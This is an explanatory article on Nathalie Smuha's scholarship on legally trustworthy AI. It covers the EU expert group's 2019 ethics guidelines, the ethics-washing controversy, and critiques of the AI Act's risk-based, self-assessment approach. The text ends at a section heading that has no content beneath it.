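# Nathalie Smuha on legally trustworthy AI and the rule of law

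## Smuha's role in the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI

Nathalie Smuha is a legal scholar and philosopher at the University of Toronto who studies how artificial intelligence affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She coordinated the expert group that wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, and later criticized the EU's binding AI law, the AI Act of 2024. Her central claim is that AI deserves trust only if the law governing it protects fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. In 2021 she and her co-authors named this standard "legally trustworthy AI", and in her view EU law does not yet meet it. Her book *Algorithmic Rule By Law* extends the argument to governments that use algorithms to apply and enforce the law.

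The terms "fundamental rights" and "rule of law" recur throughout this work. Fundamental rights are those in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. A public authority may limit most of them, but only on the basis of a law, for a legitimate aim, and no further than is necessary and proportionate. A few, such as freedom from torture, cannot be limited. The rule of law is the principle that the law binds those who hold public power and applies equally to everyone, and that independent courts can review what officials do. A welfare office that stops someone's benefit, for example, needs a legal ground, has to treat like cases alike, and may have to defend the decision before a judge.

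Smuha studied law and philosophy at KU Leuven in Belgium and earned another law degree at the University of Chicago. According to Knowledge4Innovation's profile *Nathalie Smuha*, she then advised companies on EU competition law at an international firm in Brussels, and returned to Leuven's law faculty in 2017 as an assistant lecturer. In 2018 she won a research fellowship from FWO, the Flemish science foundation. Around the same time she coordinated the expert group at DG Connect, the European Commission's department for digital policy. Research Portal's entry *Nathalie Smuha* dates her doctoral thesis, *The Algorithmic Leviathan and the Rule of Law*, to 2022; its subtitle already contains the phrase "algorithmic rule by law". She stayed at Leuven as a postdoctoral fellow and, from 2023, as a part-time assistant professor. According to Jackman Law (2025), the University of Toronto's law faculty,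 her post there began on 1 August 2025. The Jean Monnet Program's *Nathalie Smuha* says she has also been a scientific expert for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, advising the committee that worked on its AI convention.

### The expert group and the 2019 guidelines

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and appointed 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and other civil society groups. It asked them to write ethics guidelines for those who build and use AI, and to recommend policies to the EU institutions and member states.

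The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists Smuha as coordinator and contact person; she was not one of the group's 52 members. A notice in the draft says that Commission staff "facilitated" the work and that the views were the group's own. The guidelines are therefore evidence of what the 52 members could agree on, but poor evidence of what Smuha thought. She gives her own position in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), along with a detailed inside account of the process. The article is also a defence of work she had helped to run, and should be read as one.

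The group met nine times in nine months. It published a draft on 18 December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations, and published the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. By Smuha's account, the members disagreed until the last hour of the last meeting, mostly about whether to mention artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can.

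The group's guidelines define AI as trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with all applicable laws, and ethical AI adheres to ethical principles and values. Robustness must be both technical and social, because a system can do harm even when its makers mean well.

The December draft had only two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. The group had included respect for fundamental rights, compliance with regulation and adherence to ethical principles under "ethical purpose". Commenters objected that this conflated law with ethics and might lead companies to think that legal duties were as optional as the rest of the document. In response, the group formed a small "legal task force" to review the text, which led to the separate "lawful" component.

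The group treated lawfulness as a separate component but did not develop it. The final guidelines cover only the ethical and robust components, on the assumption that everyone already obeys the law. That was reasonable for a voluntary ethics document, but it meant that "lawful" required only compliance with existing laws. The guidelines did not address whether those laws protected people well enough, a question that Smuha's later work is largely an attempt to answer.

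For the other two components the group moved from the abstract to the concrete. It began with four principles, which it drew from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and what it is for. From these it derived seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight: people stay able to make their own informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system;
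- technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and reliable, resists attack, and has a fallback plan for when it fails;
- privacy and data governance: the data are of good quality, and only the right people have access to them;
- transparency: developers can trace and explain what the system did, and they communicate its limits;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the makers avoid unfair bias, design for users of all abilities, and consult those affected;
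- societal and environmental wellbeing: the makers consider effects on the environment, on society and on democracy;
- accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

A long list of practical questions follows that developers can use to check a system against each requirement. The group wanted to test these questions on real cases before publication but ran out of time, so it persuaded the Commission to run a pilot from June to December 2019 instead.

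The guidelines were not binding, and a company that ignored them faced no penalty. The group could not change this, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and expert groups cannot create law. The second task gave the members more freedom. In the *Policy and Investment Recommendations* of 26 June 2019, they called on the EU to explore binding rules for the uses of AI that worried them most. As Smuha reports, they also urged it to consider mandatory traceability, mandatory auditability and oversight before deployment for systems that could significantly affect human lives. She reads this as a proposal to turn the guidelines' requirements into law.

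### The charge of ethics washing

By then one of the group's members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, had publicly attacked the guidelines. His op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe* appeared in the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, the same week as the guidelines. In it he called them a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best in the world on their subject. Times Higher Education reported that he described ethics washing to a conference of university leaders that month as a tactic in which companies cultivate debates about ethics to delay or avoid regulation.

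His main evidence was what happened to the "red lines". The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define what nobody in Europe should do with AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two ran several workshops and proposed prohibitions that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pressed for the term to be removed. The words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" do not appear in the final version. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave the same account and said that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, had pushed hardest for the deletion. Digitaleurope's head declined to comment.

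The group's membership gives this account some support. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 23 of the 52 members came from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM, and three more from lobbying associations, together making up half the group. Four were experts in ethics. The December draft also fits this account. It lists the same four uses under the milder heading "critical concerns", after a notice that the members "did not reach agreement" on how far each one was a concern.

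Smuha's article gives several replies, some stronger than others. She points out that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent. None did, including Metzinger. But a consensus rule also lets a determined faction block a sentence it dislikes. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if a different passage, on the long-term risks of very advanced AI, stayed in the text. It was reduced to a footnote. If two members could achieve that, 26 could have blocked a list of prohibitions.

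The same episode also supports Smuha's point that the most heated disputes often did not divide the members by interest group. Her examples are the disputes over general intelligence and over the principle that AI should do good. They do not include the red lines, on which Metzinger and Pachl both describe industry members taking the same side.

Her case is stronger on the text itself. Metzinger overstated the change when he complained that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. The final guidelines describe certain rights as absolute, with human dignity as the example, and advise against going ahead with a system in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The group did remove the list of specific forbidden uses, which is a practical loss because a developer who reads that dignity is absolute must still decide whether scoring citizens violates it,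 a question that a ban on scoring citizens would have settled.

In excerpts republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger also calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He argues that only people can be trustworthy, and that robust AI would simply make an untrustworthy company better at behaving badly. Smuha replies that the revised guidelines apply the word to the whole arrangement around an AI system, including the people who build and run it. This answers Metzinger's objection to the word but does less to address the problem of untrustworthy companies, which voluntary guidelines cannot restrain.

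Metzinger and Smuha disagreed less on that last point than their quarrel suggests. Metzinger wanted rules that were binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate. Smuha wrote that ethics and law were both necessary and that neither was sufficient. She called criticism of the guidelines for being voluntary "wrongly addressed", since the Commission had set the mandate. She added that many EU laws already applied to AI, that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones, and that within three months the same experts had recommended binding rules. In a reply to her article in the same journal, Molavi (2019) questioned the group's diversity, argued for effective red lines and a focus on law enforcement, and warned of "ethics shopping", in which companies pick whichever code suits them.

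### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. Within that time, the Commission instead published a White Paper, a consultation document, on 19 February 2020, which disappointed many of the experts. Two of the group's ethicists wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own advisers. The Commission proposed the legislation on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023 and formally adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in the spring of 2024. It entered into force on 1 August that year.

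The guidelines clearly influenced the AI Act. In the memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal, the Commission said it had derived the requirements for riskier systems from the expert group's work, and the adopted Act's preamble lists all seven of the group's requirements. Human oversight, data governance, transparency, and accuracy and robustness became legal duties under nearly the same names. Traceability became a duty to keep automatic logs. Non-discrimination was narrowed, chiefly to a duty to examine training data for bias, and the Act largely left environmental wellbeing to voluntary codes of conduct.

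Some of the deleted red lines also returned in the Act. It bans social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines. Military systems, including autonomous weapons, fall outside the Act.

So if the guidelines were an attempt to prevent regulation, the attempt failed. It is harder to say whether they delayed it. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time, which set that discussion back some months, but no one can know whether a law would have come sooner if the Commission had started with one.

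The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, and the duties depend on the tier.

| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose |
| High-risk | Systems that screen job applicants, assess benefit claims or assist judges; safety components of products such as medical devices | Permitted, subject to special requirements |
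| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be told that they are dealing with AI or with artificial content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; most video games | Almost no new duties |

During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The bans applied first, in February 2025 (Aronssohn, 2025, *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses*), and the other duties follow in stages.

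Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. Before doing so, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, which most providers may carry out themselves. The deployer, called the "user" in the 2021 proposal, is whoever uses the system in the course of its work. If a software company sells a city a program that assesses benefit claims, the company is the provider, the city is the deployer, and the person making the claim is neither. The deployer has fewer duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee the system.

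## What "legally trustworthy AI" demands of the law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act set out duties for providers and deployers but gave no rights to the people their systems affect. This was one of the main complaints in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021), a response to the Commission's public consultation. Smuha and her six co-authors welcomed the move to binding rules and supported the aim of protecting fundamental rights. But they concluded that the proposal fell short of legally trustworthy AI because it would not protect those rights well enough and neglected the rule of law and democracy.

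Seven members of the LEADS Lab at the University of Birmingham, which studies law, ethics and accountability in digital societies, submitted the response on 5 August 2021. Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, headed the lab, and Smuha was a visiting researcher there. Smuha is listed first, but the authors did not specify who wrote which part, so the argument belongs to all seven. Two footnotes cite earlier work by Smuha and Yeung. Smuha had written in 2020 about the need to turn general human rights into concrete rules for AI, and Yeung had told the Commission what was wrong with regulating AI through a list of risky uses.

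### Why obeying the law is not enough

The expert group's 2019 guidelines called AI lawful if it complied with all applicable laws. Smuha and colleagues first explain what law adds to ethics. Legal rules are binding, authorities can investigate breaches, and courts can order violators to stop or pay compensation. These powers give trustworthiness "teeth", as the authors put it, but they achieve little if the rules are weak. If no law stopped employers from scoring job applicants in secret, an employer who did so would be complying fully, but the applicants would have no more reason to trust the system.

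The authors find support for this in the Commission's own conduct. By proposing a new regulation, it had accepted that compliance with the existing laws was insufficient. That is a fair point against the Commission, but it shows only that the old law had gaps, not which values a new law should protect. For those, the authors rely on the EU's founding treaty and the expert group's policy recommendations. The treaty commits the Union to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so an EU institution could hardly reject them, and the recommendations had called for a regulatory framework that protects the same three.

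Legally trustworthy AI has two requirements. The legal framework that governs AI must promote all three values, and AI systems must not damage them. The authors make the second requirement depend on the framework, because a good enough law allows systems that threaten these values only with proper precautions, or not at all.

Taken literally, the definition has the odd result that a harmless spam filter would fail it in any country with poor AI law. The concept works better as a test of laws than of products, and the authors mostly use it that way. Focusing on the law also makes sense because people often do not know that an AI system is assessing them, and they can rarely inspect it if they do. A claimant whose benefits depend on a program may happen to have a careful provider, but can count on careful treatment only if the law requires it of every provider.

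### The three pillars

The authors call the three values "pillars". They give the law a function under each one and test the proposal against it.

To protect fundamental rights, the law must assign responsibility for both harms and wrongs. Police who secretly track someone without good reason wrong that person even if they cause no harm. The authors cite Clearview AI, an American company that had collected three billion facial images from Facebook, YouTube and other websites, and whose database some law enforcement agencies had used. Few of the people in those images could have known there was anything to object to, so the law has to place duties on those who build and use such systems.

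Their main criticism here was that the Commission had treated the protection of rights as a technical task for providers. The Commission had also relied on a closed list of high-risk uses, and could later add uses only within eight fixed areas. The list left out software that predicts where crimes will happen, because the entries on policing covered assessments of individual people. Such software can still send officers to the same poor neighbourhoods repeatedly. The prohibitions also had gaps. One banned harmful manipulation through "subliminal" techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, so it might not have covered a chatbot that talked people into revealing their passwords.

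The rule of law requires clear, mutually consistent rules and effective enforcement. Smuha and colleagues thought the proposal relied far too heavily on providers to check their own systems, and was in danger of "collapsing into little more than self-regulation". People affected by a system could not make up for this, because the proposal gave them no right to complain to an authority or to obtain redress. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already offered both. National authorities could order a company to withdraw a system, but they would have had to find violations without complaints to guide them. Smuha and colleagues pointed out that a lack of resources had already weakened enforcement of the GDPR.

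They also found it unclear how the proposal fitted with other laws. For example, they could not tell whether a member state could still set stricter rules, such as a complete ban on police use of biometric systems.

Democracy, the remaining pillar, requires transparency, accountability and public participation. The proposal's main fault here was that it gave the public no say in the decisions it left open. The Commission would consult experts before extending the high-risk list but had no duty to consult anyone else. Deployers received information about a system's accuracy and limits, but the people assessed by the system had no right to see it.

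Many of the practical details would come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the law's requirements. In principle anyone can help write them, but consumer and civil society groups usually have too little money and specialist knowledge to do so. This matters because some of the technical questions a standard might settle are also political, such as how much more often a system may misjudge one ethnic group than another.

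Some of the authors' remedies serve more than one pillar. One is a proposed right not to be subjected to prohibited systems, or to high-risk systems that do not meet the requirements. Providers would then owe their duties to individuals as well as to the regulator, and individuals could enforce them.

### Rights and acceptable risk

The central argument of the response concerns the difference between a right and a risk. Under human rights law, a public authority that wants to interfere with someone's rights faces a demanding test, which Smuha and colleagues divide into three elements:

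1. The interference must meet the Charter's conditions: a basis in law, a legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.
2. Whoever wants to interfere must show that these conditions hold. The person affected does not have to prove the opposite.
3. An independent body, such as a court or tribunal, decides whether they have shown it.

The authors stress that rights are not just interests to be balanced against other interests. Rights law does involve weighing, since judging proportionality means weighing an aim against the damage done in pursuing it. But the rights test starts from a presumption against the interference, and convenience or efficiency alone cannot overcome it. The authors object to weighing without that presumption, as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, where privacy is one item among many and a large enough commercial gain can outweigh it.

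The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) set out a different procedure. Article 9 required a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. The provider had to identify the known and foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they were, and reduce them until the remaining danger, called the "residual risk", "is judged acceptable". Article 9 did not specify who would judge this, but it made the provider responsible for managing risk. A company that wanted to sell a system would therefore decide how much danger to other people's rights was acceptable. It had to tell the deployer about the residual risks, but it did not have to consult the people who would bear them.

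An example shows how much the two procedures differ. Suppose a border authority wants software that reads travellers' faces during interviews and flags anyone who seems to be lying. The Commission's proposal listed emotion-detection systems used at the border as high-risk, so it permitted them subject to requirements.

Under the rights test, the authority would first need a law that allows it to use the software. The authority's aim of detecting false statements is probably legitimate. It would then have to show that the software is necessary, meaning that it helps to detect false statements and that a less intrusive method, such as better training for interviewers, would not work as well. The authority would probably fail to show that the software helps. The authors call emotion recognition pseudoscience, and they cite a study prepared for the Commission's own impact assessment which found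 that it lacks scientific reliability and validity. Even if the software worked, the authority would have to justify reading every traveller's emotions to catch a few liars. If a traveller sued, a court would decide whether it had done so.

Under the proposal, the provider would do most of the work. It might find that the software makes more mistakes with travellers from certain countries, retrain it on more varied faces, and make sure an officer can overrule it. It would test the software against thresholds it had chosen itself and judge the remaining errors acceptable. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules, and enter the system in a public database. The proposal required an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so an honest provider might abandon the software, but the provider would decide what was appropriate. Nobody would have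 to ask whether the border authority needed the software.

The European Commission addressed this in recital 41, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which stated that listing a system as high-risk did not make its use lawful. The Charter and other laws would still apply, and the recital mentioned polygraphs and tools that detect emotions. The conformity assessment would therefore be in addition to the rights test. A traveller could still take the border authority to court, where the CE mark would not decide the case.

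This reply refutes the boldest version of the critique. Smuha and colleagues wrote that companies and authorities could deploy systems that interfere with fundamental rights as long as they met the proposal's requirements, which overlooks the other laws they would have to obey. The practical complaint still holds, because the traveller would have to find out that the software had influenced a decision, work out how, and then pay for a lawsuit. The proposal offered little help with any of this. Smuha and colleagues also had reason to ask why the Commission would allow the sale of a product that almost nobody could lawfully use.

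The authors' own position faces a difficulty, because necessity depends on how someone uses a system, which the provider may be unable to foresee. In their example, a program identifies teenagers who might reoffend, so that they can receive therapy. If an authority uses the same results to decide who gets benefits or a school place, the effect on the teenagers' rights is entirely different. The authors doubt that the average provider has the expertise to think through such cases, yet they recommend that providers assess necessity and proportionality themselves, in plain language and open to independent review. The deployer, who knows what the system is for, would often be better placed to make this assessment.

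The other difficulty is that the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states. The test therefore applies readily to a border authority, but much less clearly to a private employer or a shop. The authors wanted the AI Act to impose a direct duty on private companies to respect fundamental rights, and pointed to the GDPR, which applies to both public and private bodies. Their case was reasonable, given how much power such companies have over people, but it was a case for extending existing rights law.

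### The Commission's case

In the memorandum accompanying its proposal, the Commission said it wanted AI to be safe and to respect fundamental rights, but also wanted to encourage investment and create a single European market for AI. It therefore limited the proposal to the "minimum necessary requirements". It considered options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI systems, and chose binding rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Most respondents to its 2020 consultation, which drew 1,215 contributions, supported a risk-based approach.

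Legal certainty was a large part of the argument. Some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and a company selling across Europe might have had to follow many different sets. With a fixed list of high-risk uses, companies would also know in advance whether the requirements applied to them. Smuha and colleagues understood the appeal of a list but expected it to reduce legal certainty, because companies would try to argue that their systems fell just outside a category.

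The European Commission defended self-assessment by noting that AI regulation was at an early stage, that the sector was very innovative, and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up. It said that internal checks by providers, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, "could be an effective and reasonable solution". Cost was a weaker argument, since the Commission itself estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The shortage of auditors was a better reason to avoid independent checks in 2021, but it becomes less persuasive as more people learn to do the work.

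The strongest part of the Commission's case is that the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to. The Commission based the proposal mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which permits common rules for the internal market. It relied on Article 16, which covers data protection, for the specific restrictions on police use of facial recognition and similar systems. Neither article gives the EU a general power to protect fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy from AI.

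The authors concede on their first page that they are not judging the proposal by EU constitutional law, and that some of their amendments might be impossible on the proposal's legal basis. In that case, they ask the Commission to act on those amendments through another law.

This concession means that a proposal can fall short of legally trustworthy AI without its drafters having made a mistake, because the remedy may have been beyond their powers. The authors mostly do not say which of their recommendations this affects. They acknowledge that regulating military AI might need a different legal basis, but they leave readers to work out whether many other recommendations, such as the new rights for individuals, were within the Commission's powers. Their critique is therefore better at showing what EU law as a whole lacked than what the Commission should have written in 2021.

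This problem does not affect some of their most important demands. The proposal already required independent checks for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, and for AI in products such as medical devices. Extending those checks to other high-risk systems would have needed no new kind of power. The Commission had made a policy choice in these cases, which the authors could fairly criticise.

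### A different objection: trust and risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), three scholars at the University of Oxford, criticized the idea of acceptable risk on different grounds. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, they reviewed earlier research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector. They argued that the EU had adopted a simplistic idea of trust by defining trustworthy AI as AI whose risks are acceptable, and that the EU was "overselling its regulatory ambition".

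They object to a central promise of the proposal, the Commission's flat statement in its memorandum that its preferred option would increase people's trust in AI. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) explains that the EU hoped managing the risks of AI would increase trust, and that trust would lead people to buy more and companies to innovate more. In an earlier version of their article, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) called the prospects of this uncertain and warned that people's actual trust might not match how trustworthy a system is. People might trust a bad system because it carries an official mark, or distrust a good one because they distrust the welfare office that uses it.

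Laux and his co-authors agree with Smuha's group that a system does not become trustworthy just because someone has judged its risks acceptable. Smuha's group objects that the wrong party makes this judgement and applies the wrong test, and holds that better law can correct both. Laux's group asks whether regulation, even if improved, can produce trust at all. If the EU banned lie-detecting software at its borders, for example, travellers might trust border officers no more than before.

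This weakens one argument that might otherwise help Smuha persuade governments and companies, namely that stronger legal protection will lead more people to use AI. The case for her standard therefore has to rest on the protection itself. But this does not refute her position, because legally trustworthy AI is a standard for what deserves trust, and a system can meet it even if nobody trusts it.

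## Whether the AI Act as adopted meets those demands

The Parliament and the member states negotiated for more than two years, and the Act they adopted in 2024 partly meets the recommendations of Smuha and colleagues. The table compares eight points. The last is an option for providers that lawmakers added after the 2021 recommendations.

| Subject | Recommendation in 2021 | Adopted Act | Match |
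|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Ban use by police and other authorities with coercive power; treat other uses as high-risk | Bans it at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions; other uses, including by police, are high-risk | Partial |
| Live facial recognition in public | Extend the ban on police use to other public authorities, and perhaps to companies | Bans police use only, except to find victims, prevent imminent threats or locate suspects of serious crimes | None |
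| Complaints | A complaints procedure and a right to redress | Anyone may complain to the national authority; no new right to redress | Partial |
| Explanation of decisions | Information on how a system affects people, with reasons for adverse decisions | People can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them | Partial |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Providers must justify interferences with rights as necessary and proportionate | Public bodies and some private deployers must assess effects on rights before using a high-risk system | Partial |
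| Independent checks before release | Extend them to more systems, such as those for policing and migration | Self-assessment for nearly all listed uses; outside checks for some biometric systems | None |
| Standard-setting | Active involvement of public-interest groups | Calls for balanced participation and creates an advisory forum, but gives such groups no veto | Partial |
| Exempting listed systems | The proposal had no such option | Providers may decide that their own listed system poses no significant risk | Weaker than the proposal |

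The clearest gains are for people affected by AI systems, who had no rights under the proposal. Article 85 (Eduverse, *Remedies and penalties*) lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the national authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no right to a decision. Under the European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), someone who loses a welfare benefit after an AI system was used in the decision can ask the welfare office what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The office must also tell people that it uses such a system on them, which partly addresses the problem of unnoticed harms.

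The impact assessment improves on the 2021 recommendation in one respect, because the deployer must carry it out. But the deployer only has to describe the risks and the measures against them, not show that the system is necessary.

The exemption gives providers a power they did not have under the proposal. Under *Article 6*, as the European Commission publishes it, a provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts benefit claims by type might qualify, but not if it profiles the claimants. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but does not need approval.

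### The verdict of 2025

Smuha assessed the final law in *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha, 2025), a book chapter she wrote with Karen Yeung, the head of the Birmingham lab and a former member of the expert group. They applaud the EU for making rules on AI mandatory, but they think the rules themselves offer little more than "motherhood and apple pie", an American expression for things that nobody opposes. In their view, the Act names the right values but lets providers decide what those values require, with little outside control. They expect older laws such as the GDPR and the Charter to do more than the Act to protect those values.

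In her work with Yeung, Smuha mainly wrote the history of the Act and the account of its rules. She identifies a problem in Article 9, which still lets the provider judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The adopted version also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If no redesign could make lie-detecting software reliable, its provider could, on one reading, leave that danger out of the assessment. Smuha and Yeung think it fits the Act's purpose better to read Article 9 as keeping a product off the market if it poses an unacceptable danger that nobody can reduce. They add that member states in principle cannot fill such gaps with national laws, because the Act is meant to harmonise the rules fully.

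Yeung mainly wrote the part on enforcement, which contains most of the chapter's argument. She drew much of it from a lecture she gave in September 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. This may explain why the chapter describes the enforcement flaws of the 2021 proposal as "unaltered" in the final text. That description is fair for self-assessment but less fair for the new rights for individuals. The chapter gives the right to complain only part of a sentence and mentions the right to an explanation only in a footnote.

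### How a provider shows that it complies

Yeung's central concept is "meta-regulation", in which the law requires firms to set up their own internal controls and the authorities mainly supervise those controls. The usual justification is that firms know their products better than inspectors do and that a single detailed rulebook would not suit every firm. Yeung objects that firms then decide much of what the law means.

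The company that sells a city a program for assessing benefit claims shows how this works. Its product is on the high-risk list, so it needs a risk management system and a quality management system, along with technical documentation, automatic logs and the other features that the Act requires. Smuha and Yeung describe three routes by which it can then show compliance:

- **Self-assessment.** The company interprets the Act's often vague requirements itself, and risks a fine if it gets them wrong.
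- **A notified body.** A private organisation, which a national authority has approved and the provider pays, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation.
- **A harmonised standard.** The company follows a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Anyone who thinks that it has still broken the law must prove it.

These routes overlap. A company can follow a standard to meet the requirements, but it still needs a conformity assessment. For most listed uses, including benefits, the Act prescribes self-assessment with no role for a notified body. Even a maker of facial recognition software may assess its own product if it fully applies harmonised standards. The chapter overstates how common outside checks are when it says that providers of biometric identification must use a notified body, and correcting this strengthens its argument.

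Once the benefits company has finished its assessment and the formalities that follow, it can start selling the program. It must keep monitoring the program and report serious incidents. National authorities can demand documents, data and, in exceptional cases, source code, and they can order a recall. But they aren't required to check systems routinely before sale, and they evaluate a system only when they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk. If the company claimed to follow a standard but ignored it, nobody might find out until an authority evaluated the program.

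Licensing every hiring tool in Europe would take a great many inspectors, and the threat of heavy fines may get many firms to comply without it. But fines deter only firms that expect to be caught, so the system's strength depends on how many staff the national authorities have and how often they check. The Act settles neither.

### Whether a standard can measure a risk to rights

Following a harmonised standard is the safest choice for a provider, so Smuha and Yeung expect these voluntary standards to become binding in practice. They doubt that the standards bodies can write good standards for fundamental rights.

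Smuha and Yeung are doubtful partly because engineers and computer scientists dominate the committees, and few members know how courts decide whether an interference with a right is justified. They recall that when the expert group piloted its list of questions for developers, most respondents were baffled at being asked to consider fundamental rights at all. More human rights lawyers on the committees would help.

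Their other doubt, about whether technical standards can settle questions of rights, would remain. An engineer can measure how much of a chemical leaks from a toy, but whether a system violates a right depends on which right is at stake, who uses the system and why, and what else they could have done. CENELEC's rules require "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". A standard for the benefits program could prescribe how to count wrongful refusals and compare them between ethnic groups, but the count alone would not be enough to determine whether a difference of two percentage points was justified.

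This is a good argument against a numerical limit for "risk to fundamental rights", but it does not show that standards are useless. Courts use statistics in discrimination cases, and a standard can require tests that produce them. It can also require a provider to consult affected groups and record its reasons. But those last requirements concern a firm's procedures, and Yeung's part of the chapter criticises the practice of auditing a firm's paperwork instead of its product.

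Smuha and Yeung also object that the public cannot read harmonised standards, because they are protected by copyright and copies cost money, though a footnote qualifies this. In *Public.Resource.Org*, decided in March 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profit organisations access to four harmonised standards. The Court reasoned that such standards form part of EU law, and that people must have free access to the law. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to put them all online. But anyone who asks the Commission for a harmonised AI standard now has a strong claim to see it, so the main text is too strong in saying that the public cannot read them. The complaint about participation still holds, because a right to read a finished standard does not include a right to help write it. The Parliament and the member states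 also have no binding veto over its content.

### The evidence from toys and breast implants

Smuha and Yeung use evidence from other products to argue that self-assessment fails. Derek Larson and Sara Jordan compared toy recalls in the EU, where most makers certify their own toys, with recalls in the US, where an independent laboratory must test them. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU.

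The gap is large, but recall figures include only the dangerous toys that someone finds. About 30 national authorities in Europe search for them and alert one another, while the US relies mainly on one federal agency. If the Europeans inspect more toys, they will recall more, even if the toys in the shops are equally safe. The two sides also have different limits on chemicals, so a toy that is illegal in Europe may be legal in America. They may not count the same measures as recalls either. A better test would be to check random samples of toys from shops on both sides against the same limits. Smuha and Yeung cite earlier studies that found more injuries among workers under self-assessment, which makes the conclusion more plausible, but the toy figures alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to self-certification.

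For AI, the comparison could even make self-assessment look better than it is. An inspector can buy a toy and test it in a laboratory, but detecting an unfair pattern in benefit decisions requires records of many decisions. Authorities might therefore recall few AI systems even if the systems worked badly.

Their other example is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Smuha and Yeung write that about 40,000 women in France received them, and possibly ten times as many in Europe and worldwide. The usual figures are about 30,000 for France and more than 40,000 for Britain. Worldwide estimates run from 300,000 to 400,000, so their worldwide figure is about right, though their French figure looks too high.

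A German notified body, rather than PIP itself, had approved PIP's quality management system, under a procedure that did not require anyone to inspect the implants. The company hid the industrial silicone from the auditors, and a French court later convicted its founder of fraud. The case therefore counts against the kind of outside check that Smuha and her colleagues wanted more of in 2021, at least where the check consists of reading documents. In 2017 the Court of Justice confirmed that the old rules gave notified bodies no general duty to test devices or make unannounced visits, although they had to act on signs of a problem.

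The two examples are consistent only if the demand is more specifically that an independent body should examine the product itself. The AI Act comes closer to this than the old rules on implants did, because a notified body can ask for further tests and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. But notified bodies assess very few AI systems.

### The objection that the Act asks too much

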